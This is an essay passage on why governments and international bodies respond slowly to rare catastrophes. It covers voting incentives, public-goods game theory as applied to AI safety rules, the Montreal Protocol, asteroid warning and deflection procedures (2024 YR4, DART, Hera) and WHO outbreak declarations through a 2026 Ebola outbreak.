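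There is a little evidence that publicity helps. In the late 1990s a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the vote share of the Democrats, who held the presidency, between 1996 and 2000 was 1.9 percentage points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. They could not rule out that other differences between the counties explained the result.

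If prevention brings few votes, a government is likely to enter an emergency without the stockpile, telescope or legal authority it needs. The problem should be worse for pandemics and asteroids than for the storms and floods in these studies, because a politician is even less likely to still be in office when the preparation is needed. It is probably smaller for AI safety rules, since companies would bear much of the cost.

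Rarity also slows institutions, which *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) attributes partly to psychology. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall examples, and nobody can recall a catastrophe that has never happened. Wiener calls this the unavailability heuristic. He also describes "mass numbing", in which concern stops growing as the number of victims rises. Another problem is "underdeterrence". For example, the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company from causing a disaster that would bankrupt it or destroy the courts.

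Even when people remember a disaster, their concern about preventing another fades quickly. After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began improving the city's levees. Officials moved the completion date from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In late 2006, according to surveys that Healy and Malhotra cite, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the flood defences among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The survey questions were different, which exaggerates the fall, but concern still dropped steeply within three years of the flood.

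Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better argument for early precaution than uncertainty is. People often reduce uncertainty by trying something and seeing what happens, and Collingridge hoped to manage technology the same way, but this isn't safe when the first failure may be global.

He also expects experts to worry more than the public about very rare catastrophes, though the reverse is usually true of familiar dangers. Asteroids and engineered pandemics seem to fit this pattern. AI is a less obvious case. By September 2026, newspapers were regularly covering the possibility of AI causing human extinction, even though nothing like that had ever happened, so lack of attention is evidently not the main obstacle to a response.

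### Who pays, and who gets ahead

Countries are tempted to leave the work to others, and how much delay this causes depends on how their efforts combine. *Why Cooperate?*, a 2007 book by the economist Scott Barrett, distinguishes three types of global public good. A single best effort, such as deflecting an asteroid, can be made by one capable country on everyone's behalf. A weakest-link good, such as eradicating a disease, depends on the country that does least. An aggregate effort, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depends on the sum of all countries' contributions.

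In a simple example, three countries can each pay either 10 or nothing. In the first type, a single payment is enough to give every country a benefit of 30. In the second, every country gets 30 only if all three pay. In the third, each payment gives every country 6. The table shows one country's benefit minus its cost.

| Type of good | It pays, both others pay | It doesn't pay, both others pay | It pays alone | Nobody pays |
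|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 20 | 0 | −10 | 0 |
| Aggregate effort | 8 | 12 | −4 | 0 |

When a single best effort by one country is enough to protect everyone, each country would prefer that another pay but would rather pay than see nobody act. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* presents a hypothetical massive asteroid due to hit in 25 years and concludes that one country would deflect it alone if the technology allowed. A review of *Why Cooperate?* gives a less confident assessment of goods of this kind, because leaders would rather have another capable country pay. Both views are plausible, since a leader facing a certain impact can't wait for long, but one deciding whether to fund a telescope can leave it to a successor or an ally.

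For a weakest-link good such as disease eradication, a country does best by paying if it expects the others to pay. Countries delay when they don't trust the others to pay or can't afford their own share. Richer countries can pay for vaccination in countries that can't afford it, which costs them less than living with the disease.

The aggregate effort is the hardest. All three countries do better if everyone pays than if nobody does, but each loses 4 by paying, whatever the others do. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off. Barrett (1999) pointed out that an international system without a central authority may be unable to sustain the better outcome. Lecture slides from Ruhr University Bochum give the general condition from Barrett's later work as

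bN > 1 > b > 0

where b is the benefit to each country of one unit of spending and N is the number of countries. In the example b is 0.6 and N is 3, so each unit of spending produces 1.8 units of benefit but returns only 0.6 to the country that pays.

AI safety does not clearly belong to any one type, and people classify it differently because they picture different catastrophes. If one careless company could release a system that harms everyone, safety is a weakest-link good. Vision of Earth's *Cooperate or perish* classifies the prevention of biological weapons research this way, since a single country's programme could endanger the world. The Elders' call for rules that bind every country makes most sense on this view. People who think the main difficulty is technical may see safety as a single best effort, because one laboratory could discover how to control advanced systems and publish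 the method. If the danger grows with the total amount of risky development, safety is an aggregate effort, and each developer's caution adds to it. Barrett has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, in which states agree on what not to do, and this may better describe a proposed halt to AI development.

Treating research and its use as separate goods resolves some of the disagreement. Finding a way to control AI could be a single-best-effort problem, while getting every developer to use that method would be a weakest-link problem. For now, getting developers to use it would involve fewer parties than eradicating a disease does, because only a few companies can build frontier AI.

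But the weakest-link row of the table assumes that a party gains nothing by holding back while the others contribute. A company that skips expensive safety work might reach the market first. If being first were worth 25, the company's payoff in the second column would rise from 0 to 25, more than the 20 it gets by cooperating. The others would expect this and have less reason to contribute. Rivalry can turn a problem of trust into one where the first party to show restraint is worse off.

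Clarke and Whittlestone make the same point about states, which risk losing out to others unless they put some of their resources into military and economic competition. Carvão and colleagues write that people in American politics often describe AI as a winner-takes-all race, which can make caution look unpatriotic. A company has less incentive to race if it expects carelessness to destroy it along with everyone else. Disagreement about the size of the danger therefore makes the race harder to stop.

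Rivalry slows the response to AI the most. It can also delay the reporting of outbreaks, because a country that reports one early may lose trade and tourists to countries that have reported nothing. Nobody has a comparable reason to delay responding to an approaching asteroid.

### A fast case: the Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply in the southern spring. On 16 September 1987, 28 months later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut the production and use of CFCs. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, about three years and seven months after the discovery of the ozone hole, which is very fast by the standards of international law.

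The response to ozone depletion looks slower when counted from Molina and Rowland's warning in 1974, a span of more than 14 years. Governments used some of that time. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and countries began negotiating in the early 1980s. In March 1985, two months before the report of Antarctic ozone loss, they adopted the Vienna Convention, in which they promised to cooperate on ozone but set no limits on CFCs. When the report appeared, experienced negotiators already had a framework to work within.

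The incentives were also unusually good. US officials calculated that cutting CFCs would benefit the country far more than it cost, even if no other country did the same. In Barrett's terms, b was greater than 1 for the United States, so the dilemma in the table did not arise. A few large firms made most of the world's CFCs, so there were few opponents. In 1986 the largest of them, DuPont, came out in favour of international limits. It had good prospects of selling the substitutes, which gave it a commercial reason to support limits.

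Negotiators arranged other conditions deliberately. The treaty required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries that stayed outside, so the more countries joined, the more trade a holdout would lose. This reversed the usual effect of rivalry. According to the Ruhr University Bochum slides, states generally struggle to enforce cooperation but find it relatively easy to coordinate. The trade rules made protecting the ozone layer less a problem of enforcement and more one of coordination.

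The protocol's procedure was also faster. It needed only 11 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so no single small country could block it. Members can also tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus, and these changes bind all members without another round of ratification.

Scientists had not yet settled the cause of the ozone hole when governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty therefore required a modest first step, a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the century, and provided for regular scientific reviews. In 1990, with much stronger evidence, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

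The Montreal Protocol shows that international institutions are not always slow, but it is a single success, and other treaties have gone much less well. Future negotiators can copy its low ratification threshold and trade rules more easily than they can reproduce the availability of cheap substitutes for CFCs. AI also has few leading producers, but a more capable system has no obvious substitute, and governments disagree about whether restraint would benefit them.

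### What slowness protects against

Some delay is deliberate. Legislatures debate a bill more than once, and agencies consult the public before issuing a rule, partly to catch mistakes and partly to prevent abuse. Overreaction can be a serious mistake. Zeckhauser and Sunstein argue that people imagining a terrible outcome pay little attention to its probability, and may react almost the same way when the odds differ by a factor of 20. They call the resulting overreaction "action bias" and expect it to be worse when officials can get credit for acting. Schauer and Zeckhauser add that governments often write rules after a notorious event that is not typical of the wider problem.

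After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government responded quickly to terrorism but neglected other dangers in the years before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005. In Healy and Malhotra's figures, disaster preparedness spending rose from $1.75 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $3.55 in the three years before the 2004 election. These totals include preparedness grants to fire departments, most of them related to terrorism. Without the grants, spending fell from $1.59 to $0.53.

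People may neglect a risk before a disaster because no vivid event has drawn their attention to it, then overreact after one has. In *Availability Cascades*, Kuran and Sunstein study how mass pressure can lead to harmful regulation, and propose insulating civil servants more from public demands for new rules. This would help against panic, but it could also make officials slower to respond when the public is right.

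Hasty rules can also last too long. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed requirements may fix early assumptions about a technology in law, and that large firms may shape regulation to suit themselves. Wiener warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely.

Abuse of power is a greater worry than clumsy regulation. On 28 February 1933, the day after an arson attack on the German parliament, the government suspended civil liberties by emergency decree. The Nazis kept that decree in force until their defeat in 1945. Anyone who wants to give officials the power to act quickly against a pandemic or a dangerous AI system has to explain how the public would take that power back.

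Delay helps only if somebody uses the time to check the decision. The 1976 dispute over liability insurance for the swine flu vaccine took up much of the summer and revealed nothing about the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome. Waiting for the last of 44 required ratifications doesn't make a test-ban treaty any safer either. A court hearing, by contrast, can expose a bad order, and if the order is reversible, the court can hold the hearing after the order takes effect.

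## How asteroids are detected and deflected

Governments and scientists already have written procedures for much of the response to an asteroid threat, from the first telescope image to the recommendation of a space mission. They have used the early steps on a real threat once, in early 2025, and have tested deflection once, on an asteroid that posed no danger to Earth.

### What telescopes have found

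Large impacts are much rarer than small ones, and large asteroids are easier to find. These are rough figures of the kind NASA uses:

| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Likely effect | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 50–100 years | Explosion in the air, injuries | Under 1% |
| 50 m | 1,000 years | Could destroy a city | Under 10% |
| 140 m | 20,000 years | Regional devastation | Somewhat under half |
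| 1 km | 700,000 years | Global harm | Over 95% |
| 10 km | 100 million years | Mass extinction | Probably all, except comets |

In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. Astronomers estimate that about 25,000 such objects exist and have found fewer than half of them.

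Finding an asteroid usually removes the concern about it, because nearly all turn out to be harmless. A 140-metre asteroid hits Earth once every 20,000 years on average, which is a 0.5% chance per century. No known asteroid of that size has a significant chance of hitting in the next hundred years, so the remaining risk, about 0.3%, comes almost entirely from undiscovered ones.

Two new telescopes should find many more near-Earth asteroids. NEO Surveyor, a NASA space telescope, will detect asteroids by their heat and look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. In 2022 NASA proposed cutting the telescope's budget, and the planned launch slipped by about two years from 2026. By early 2025 the launch was planned for autumn 2027, according to the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025). The second telescope, at the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, found more than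 2,000 new asteroids in about ten hours of observing before the observatory published its first images in June 2025. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review that NASA commissioned from a US Air Force colonel, reports a projection that the two telescopes will discover about ten times as many near-Earth objects as current telescopes can.

### Who warns and who recommends

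A UN committee on space recommended creating two bodies to deal with asteroid threats in 2013, and the General Assembly endorsed them that December. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and orbit specialists that NASA coordinates, issues warnings. It had 61 signatories from 28 countries in February 2025. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), a forum of national space agencies that the European Space Agency (ESA) then chaired, recommends how to respond in space.

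A 2017 UN document sets out when each should act:

| Action | Probability of impact | Size | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Over 1% | Over 10 m | No limit |
| Governments start preparing on the ground | Over 10% | Over 20 m | Within 20 years |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Over 1% | Over 50 m | Within 50 years |

IAWN sends its warning to SMPAG and to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which passes it on to member states. Neither IAWN nor SMPAG can order a mission. That decision belongs to the governments with the rockets and money to launch one, in practice the United States, China or ESA's members, perhaps acting together. The UN Security Council has no spacecraft, but it could authorise a mission or call for one.

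### Asteroid 2024 YR4

On 27 December 2024, a NASA-funded telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid that had approached from the daytime sky and passed Earth two days earlier. Within days, the three centres that calculate impact risks (at NASA, at ESA and in Italy) found a roughly 0.05% chance that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032.

Radar might have shown almost at once whether the asteroid would hit Earth, but the asteroid was moving away fast. Goldstone in California, the only suitable radar still working, could have reached it only until about 29 December, before anyone had confirmed that it deserved special attention. A radar specialist told Borzych that the larger radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, would probably have ruled out an impact early on.

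Instead the probability climbed, and on 27 January 2025 the three centres agreed that it had passed 1%. IAWN issued its first formal warning on 29 January, 33 days after the discovery. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) put the probability at 1.3% and the size at 40 to 90 metres, with blast damage possible as far as 50 km from the impact. The UN office told member states the next day.

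The rise alarmed some people, but astronomers expect one when an asteroid is going to pass fairly close. They never know exactly where an asteroid will be years ahead, only a region in which it must lie. This region is usually long and thin, so it can be treated as a line. If the line is 1,000,000 km long, Earth covers about 13,000 km of it, and if the asteroid is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, the probability of impact is 1.3%.

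If new observations shorten the line to 800,000 km, there is an 80% chance that Earth is still on it and the impact probability rises to 1.6%. There is a 20% chance that Earth is off the line and the probability falls to zero. The weighted average is still 1.3%, so the first estimate was not a mistake. But each small improvement is more likely to raise the probability than to lower it, so the probability typically climbs slowly and then falls suddenly. For most newly found asteroids, the fall comes within days. In mid-January, Davide Farnocchia of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory estimated a 70% chance that 2024 YR4's impact probability would pass 1%.

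By the time SMPAG met on 5 and 6 February, the asteroid had met the group's thresholds for probability and time, and probably the one for size. SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group* (2025) nevertheless records a decision that it was too early to act. Borzych explains that the thresholds are guidance, and that planners expected to lose little by waiting until late April or May, when the asteroid would fade from view. Waiting was sensible, given how much they stood to learn in those weeks, but it means that meeting SMPAG's thresholds only starts a discussion about whether to plan.

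NASA's estimate of the impact probability peaked at 3.1% on 18 February, the highest anyone had calculated for an asteroid of this size or larger. ESA's peaked at 2.8%. The probability fell below 1% by 20 February, and IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004% on 24 February.

The case would have been harder if the probability of impact had still been around 3% when the asteroid faded from view. Astronomers did not expect to see it again until June 2028, and the paper *2024 YR4* (2026) judges that this would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission. DART, NASA's only deflection mission so far, took five years and three months from the start of preliminary design to impact. At that pace, a mission begun in June 2028 would reach the asteroid in September 2033, nine months after the asteroid could have hit Earth. A NASA team studied a mission that would leave in December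 2025, but the team's leader told Borzych that nobody could yet build one so quickly.

Governments would therefore have had to pay in 2025 for a spacecraft they had a 97% chance of not needing. DART cost about $325 million. A mission at that price, if certain to work, is worthwhile against a 3% chance of at least $11 billion of damage. A direct hit on a large city would cost far more than that, but much of the area at risk was ocean. People could also have evacuated, because astronomers would have known the impact point well before the end of 2032. Evacuation might well have been the better plan for an asteroid this small.

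Borzych found several weak points in the response to asteroid 2024 YR4. Wildfires forced the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to close in January, and its impact calculations depended heavily on Farnocchia, who was working from home in Idaho. Specialists who measure what asteroids are made of got no automatic alert, so some missed their chance to observe it. NASA tested such an alert with another asteroid that April. Astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope to observe 2024 YR4, but a separate request to reserve time for future threats failed.

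After the danger to Earth had passed, the asteroid could still have hit the Moon, and by June 2025 the chance of this had reached 4.3%. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimates that the impact would have released as much energy as 6.5 million tonnes of TNT and left a crater about 1 km wide. Strickland (2026) reports in *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* that researchers thought debris might endanger satellites and astronauts. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office had instructions to monitor lunar impacts.

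Two astronomers found a way to observe asteroid 2024 YR4 with the James Webb Space Telescope on 18 and 26 February 2026, two years before anyone had expected to see it again. It will pass about 21,200 km above the Moon's surface, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) gives a diameter of about 61 metres and reports that the February data rule out any impact on Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

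### DART and Hera

On 26 September 2022, NASA crashed the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), a spacecraft of about 580 kg, into the asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 km/s. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. NASA chose a pair of asteroids because a tiny change in speed is very hard to detect in an orbit around the Sun but soon alters the timing of a small, quick orbit around another asteroid.

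The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours 55 minutes by 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum for success. A 4.6% shorter period implies that orbital speed changed by about a third as much, or 1.5%. Dimorphos had been moving at about 17 cm/s, so its speed changed by about 2.7 mm/s.

The spacecraft's own momentum accounts for less than a third of this. When something hits an asteroid, debris flies back out and pushes the asteroid further, as exhaust pushes a rocket. Roughly,

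change in velocity = β × (spacecraft mass × impact speed) / asteroid mass

where β, the momentum enhancement factor, is 1 if no debris escapes. With β at 1, DART would have changed the speed by only about 0.8 mm/s. The DART team's fuller calculation, which allows for the direction of the debris, put β at about 3.6. But nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos. Across the range of densities the team considered plausible, β could be anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9.

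Changing an asteroid's speed by 2.7 mm/s ten years before an impact would move it about 2,600 km, or 40% of the Earth's radius, so an asteroid the size of Dimorphos might need several such hits. 2024 YR4 has about a fifteenth of Dimorphos's volume. If it responded in the same way, one hit would change its speed by about 4 cm/s, enough to make it miss the Earth with less than two years' lead time. The hit might also break it up, leaving pieces on course for Earth.

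ESA's Hera spacecraft has since inspected the damage, and its team released the first close-up results on 25 November 2026. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid itself and left Dimorphos tumbling. Hundreds of boulders, each a few metres across, now circle the asteroid pair. Scientists had disagreed about whether the impact would leave a crater, reshape the asteroid or change little. They found some of each, as the far side looks much as it did before.

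That surprise is a good reason to be cautious about relying on one test. Hera is due to move to within 13 km in December and release two small satellites in January 2027 to study the interior, according to The Straits Times' *New images reveal crater on asteroid struck by DART spacecraft*. Measuring the mass of Dimorphos should narrow the estimate of β, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). But that estimate will be for one asteroid, and a solid rock or a lump of metal might throw out much less debris. DART also had a well-studied target and years to prepare, so its success is little evidence that engineers could hit an unfamiliar asteroid at short notice.

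China may carry out a second test. Chinese officials have described a mission in which one spacecraft would hit 2015 XF261, an asteroid about 30 metres wide, while another watches, and have aimed to launch it around 2027. The test would be useful partly because the asteroid is so different in size from the first test's target.

### Nuclear explosions and moved impact points

A spacecraft collision may be too weak to deflect an asteroid a kilometre or more across, or a smaller one found with little warning. The main alternative is to set off a nuclear device nearby, which would vaporise some of the surface and push the asteroid away from the blast.

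The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans its members from setting off nuclear explosions in space, even to deflect an asteroid. China and France never joined. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans states from putting nuclear weapons in orbit around Earth or stationing them in space, but lawyers disagree about whether this covers a device launched straight at an asteroid. The Security Council could probably override both treaties if none of its five permanent members vetoed the decision. A member of the test ban can also withdraw with three months' notice. A state facing catastrophe could also plead necessity, a defence in international law for breaking an obligation when nothing else will avert a grave danger.

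A government that expected millions of deaths would presumably launch even if the law forbade it. The law matters more in the years before such an emergency, because it stops the countries bound by it from testing a method that would have to work the first time they needed it.

Liability is a problem even without nuclear weapons. Deflecting an asteroid moves its predicted impact point across the Earth's surface until the asteroid misses the planet. For 2024 YR4, the strip of possible impact points ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic and Africa to South Asia. If a spacecraft delivered only half the planned push, an asteroid heading for Colombia might instead hit Nigeria, which was not in danger before the attempt.

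Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, regardless of fault. Nigeria would argue that the spacecraft caused the damage. The launching state would answer that an asteroid is not a space object under the convention, and that it had acted to save lives. No court has ruled on a similar case. The uncertainty could make a country that is able to deflect an asteroid hesitate, since it faces no comparable claim if it does nothing. Governments could remove much of this uncertainty by agreeing beforehand to share the cost of compensation.

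### Sagan and Ostro's warning

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* that anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. They thought misuse might be a greater danger than natural impacts, since impacts large enough to threaten civilisation are extremely rare. They supported searching for asteroids but opposed building deflection systems before they were needed.

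Someone who wanted to cause an asteroid impact could use a deflection device to turn a near miss into a hit. Ignoring the pull of Earth's gravity, if the device can shift an asteroid by one Earth radius, there are three times as many near misses it could turn into hits as there are natural hits. If it can shift an asteroid by ten Earth radii, there are 120 times as many.

Critics replied that an asteroid makes a poor weapon. The attacker would have to wait years for it to arrive, while astronomers everywhere could watch its orbit change and other countries could push it back. Steering an asteroid onto a chosen country takes far more precision than making it miss the planet, and a state able to do it would already have missiles that arrive in half an hour. These objections are convincing about governments that want to win a war, but less so about a leader who doesn't care what survives, the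 case that worried Sagan and Ostro most.

Their advice also conflicts directly with the argument for preparing early. Governments have so far ended up between the two positions. They search widely and test small impactors, which can barely move a large asteroid, but they keep no nuclear deflection system ready. This limits opportunities for misuse but leaves people little protection against a large comet found a year before impact.

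### Why the rarest danger has the clearest procedure

Part of the explanation is that anyone with the observations can calculate an asteroid's path, so three centres can check one another's figures and interpret a 1% threshold in much the same way. The incentives also favour action, since deflection needs only what Barrett calls a single best effort, and nobody gains much from delay.

The rarity of warnings probably helped too. Governments easily agreed to IAWN's threshold because they expected it to place almost no burden on them. The network had existed for more than eleven years before it issued its first warning. The new telescopes may make warnings more frequent, and officials would then learn whether the public tolerates repeated false alarms.

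The procedure is also much clearer about the cheap stages of the response than about the expensive ones. In January 2025, a notice went to every UN member state three days after the three centres reached agreement. There is no comparable rule for who pays for a spacecraft, who launches it or who compensates the victims if the mission only partly succeeds. SMPAG has a legal working group studying such questions, but funding for its coordinator ran out in August 2024, and the group was still looking for more six months later.

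## How outbreaks are detected, declared and contained

The written procedure for outbreaks is older than the one for asteroids, and officials have used it far more often. It relies on clinics that may lack the right test and on governments that may prefer not to disclose an outbreak.

### The International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations are the treaty rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. The current version dates from 2005 and covers almost every country. It sets out roughly six steps:

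1. Detection. Each country must watch for unusual illnesses and deaths, and national officials must assess urgent reports within 48 hours.
2. Notice. Officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If the answer to any two is yes, they must tell WHO within 24 hours.
3. Verification. WHO can also pick up news reports or doctors' messages and ask the government about them. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply.
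4. Advice. WHO's Director-General convenes an emergency committee of outside experts.
5. Declaration. The Director-General decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), a formal alarm for an extraordinary event that could spread between countries and may need a coordinated response.
6. Recommendations. WHO issues temporary advice on matters such as screening and travel, which lapses after three months unless WHO renews it.

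The advice of WHO's emergency committee does not bind the Director-General. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring mpox a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one.

WHO's recommendations do not bind governments either. A country that restricts travel more than WHO advises is supposed to justify this scientifically, but it faces no penalty if it doesn't. When Tedros declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, he advised against travel restrictions. The next day the United States announced a ban on most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. Governments deciding whether to report an outbreak know that other countries may respond with travel bans. South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had stopped flights from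 southern Africa.

In June 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations. The changes took effect in September 2025 for all countries except those that had rejected them, including the United States. The main addition is a higher level of alarm called a "pandemic emergency". This is a public health emergency of international concern caused by an infectious disease that is spreading widely in several countries, overwhelming their health systems and causing serious social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so. The emergency must also require a faster and more coordinated international response. Because a high risk is enough, the Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before there is a pandemic.

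Negotiators also discussed an earlier, lower level of alert but left it out of the amendments. The amendments therefore did little about the period when officials are unsure whether an outbreak qualifies as a PHEIC, and some of the longest delays have occurred in that period.

### How long declarations take

| Outbreak | WHO learned of it | PHEIC declared | Delay | Cases reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
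| Ebola, West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 days | About 1,700 |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | 1 August 2018 | 17 July 2019 | 350 days | About 2,500 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 days | About 7,800 |
| Bundibugyo Ebola, Congo and Uganda | 5 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 12 days | 10 confirmed, 246 suspected |

The starting dates are not quite equivalent. The 2014 and 2018 dates are when governments notified WHO. WHO learned of COVID-19 from public reports, and in May 2026 it received an alert about an unidentified illness. The 2026 delay was only two days if counted from the laboratory's confirmation of Ebola.

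During the 350-day delay, the emergency committee met in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. Each time it advised against a PHEIC, partly because members feared that other countries would respond with travel and trade restrictions. Health workers began vaccinating people a week after the outbreak was announced. The table measures only the time to declaration, and a response can begin early even when the declaration is late.

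In *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses* (2018), Hoffman and Silverberg compared the 2009 flu pandemic, the West African Ebola epidemic and the Zika epidemic of 2015–16. They concluded that slow international mobilisation caused more of the delay than poor surveillance did. In their three cases, the response was faster when the disease was new and when Americans were among the infected. It was no faster when the disease was more severe or threatened more people. Three cases are too few to establish these patterns, and Hoffman and Silverberg called them hypotheses.

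Mullen and colleagues (2020) read 66 emergency committee statements on nine events and checked which of the three parts of the PHEIC definition each one relied on. They found that committees often failed to explain which parts an event met and interpreted the same words differently from one outbreak to the next. A 2025 study in BMC Public Health analysed 101 statements. These provide less evidence than statements on 101 separate emergencies would, because committees issue a new statement each time they review the same emergency.

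The 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021, covers the stages before a declaration. It gives health officials 7 days to detect an outbreak after it starts, 1 day to notify the responsible authorities and 7 more days to complete the first response, such as sending investigators and starting laboratory tests. Bochner and colleagues (2023) applied it to 41 outbreaks and other health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71% and the response target in 49%, but met all three in only 27%. Officials can use the target to see which stage is slow, although they often have to guess when an outbreak started and move the date earlier as evidence emerges.

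### What a week cost in 2020

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group that WHO set up at its members' request, reconstructed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in a 2021 report. Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed an unusual cluster of pneumonia cases in late December 2019. The city's health commission sent hospitals urgent notices on 30 December, and WHO found public reports of the outbreak the next day. WHO asked China for confirmation on 1 January and received it on 3 January. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and two days later Thailand reported the first case outside China. On 20 January China confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. The emergency committee was split when it met on 22 and 23 January, and Tedros waited until it met again on 30 January to declare a PHEIC.

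The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January, which would put the avoidable delay at about eight days. It was more critical of the weeks that followed, when most governments waited to see what would happen, and it called February 2020 a lost month. Many governments acted only in March, around the time Tedros began to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word that then had no legal force under the regulations.

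Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths would have been prevented by acting earlier in March. Their model covered more than 3,000 counties and accounted for commuting between them and for unreported infections. They used reported cases and deaths to estimate how far transmission fell in each county after 15 March, then moved those reductions earlier and reran the simulated epidemic up to 3 May. In the version they released that May, acting one week earlier prevented about 36,000 of some 65,000 deaths (55%), and acting two weeks earlier prevented about 54,000 (83%).

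The UK Covid-19 Inquiry reported in November 2025 that if England had locked down on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in the first wave, a reduction of 48%. It added that milder measures, taken even earlier, might have made a lockdown unnecessary. The figure of 23,000 matches an estimate by Knock and colleagues (2021), who fitted a model of England's regions, hospitals and care homes to data on deaths, admissions and tests. Their 95% range was about 10,000 to 33,000 lives saved.

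Both calculations assume that people would have reduced their contacts just as much a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths. That is doubtful, though a clear government warning might have persuaded many of them. The calculations also end in May and July, so they don't show how many of the people saved would have died in a later wave. The statistician Simon Wood inferred from death records that infections in the UK were already falling before 23 March because people had changed their behaviour. If he is right, an earlier legal order would have saved fewer lives than the inquiry's figure.

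In both countries a week's delay roughly doubled deaths, about as expected from exponential growth. The agreement between the two models is weaker evidence than it looks because they share their most questionable assumption. It is much more certain that delay increased deaths than that it doubled them.

### Fast vaccines and slow deliveries

The UK authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The fastest previous vaccine, for mumps, took about four years to develop. But by the end of 2021, fewer than a tenth of people in the poorest countries had received at least one dose, compared with roughly three-quarters in rich countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, had aimed to cover 20% of people in each country by then. Watson and colleagues (2022) estimated that meeting this goal would have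 averted 45% more deaths in low-income countries than vaccines actually did.

In 2021 the G7 endorsed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready for large-scale production within 100 days of the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Nearly all the time saved comes from work done beforehand. Researchers develop a prototype vaccine for each family of dangerous viruses, so that in an outbreak they only have to insert the new virus's genetic material. Regulators approve trial designs in advance, and manufacturers keep production lines available.

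The mission's timeline leaves out two of the slowest periods. It starts at the declaration, so it would have started 350 days late in the 2018 Congolese outbreak. It ends when products are ready to manufacture, before anyone has to pay for or deliver them.

### The 2026 Ebola epidemic

In 2026 an outbreak of a rare species of Ebola tested all of these arrangements. Most Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of the Congo have involved the Zaire species, which has an approved vaccine, Ervebo. This one was caused by Bundibugyo virus, which scientists first identified in Uganda in 2007 and which had no approved vaccine or treatment.

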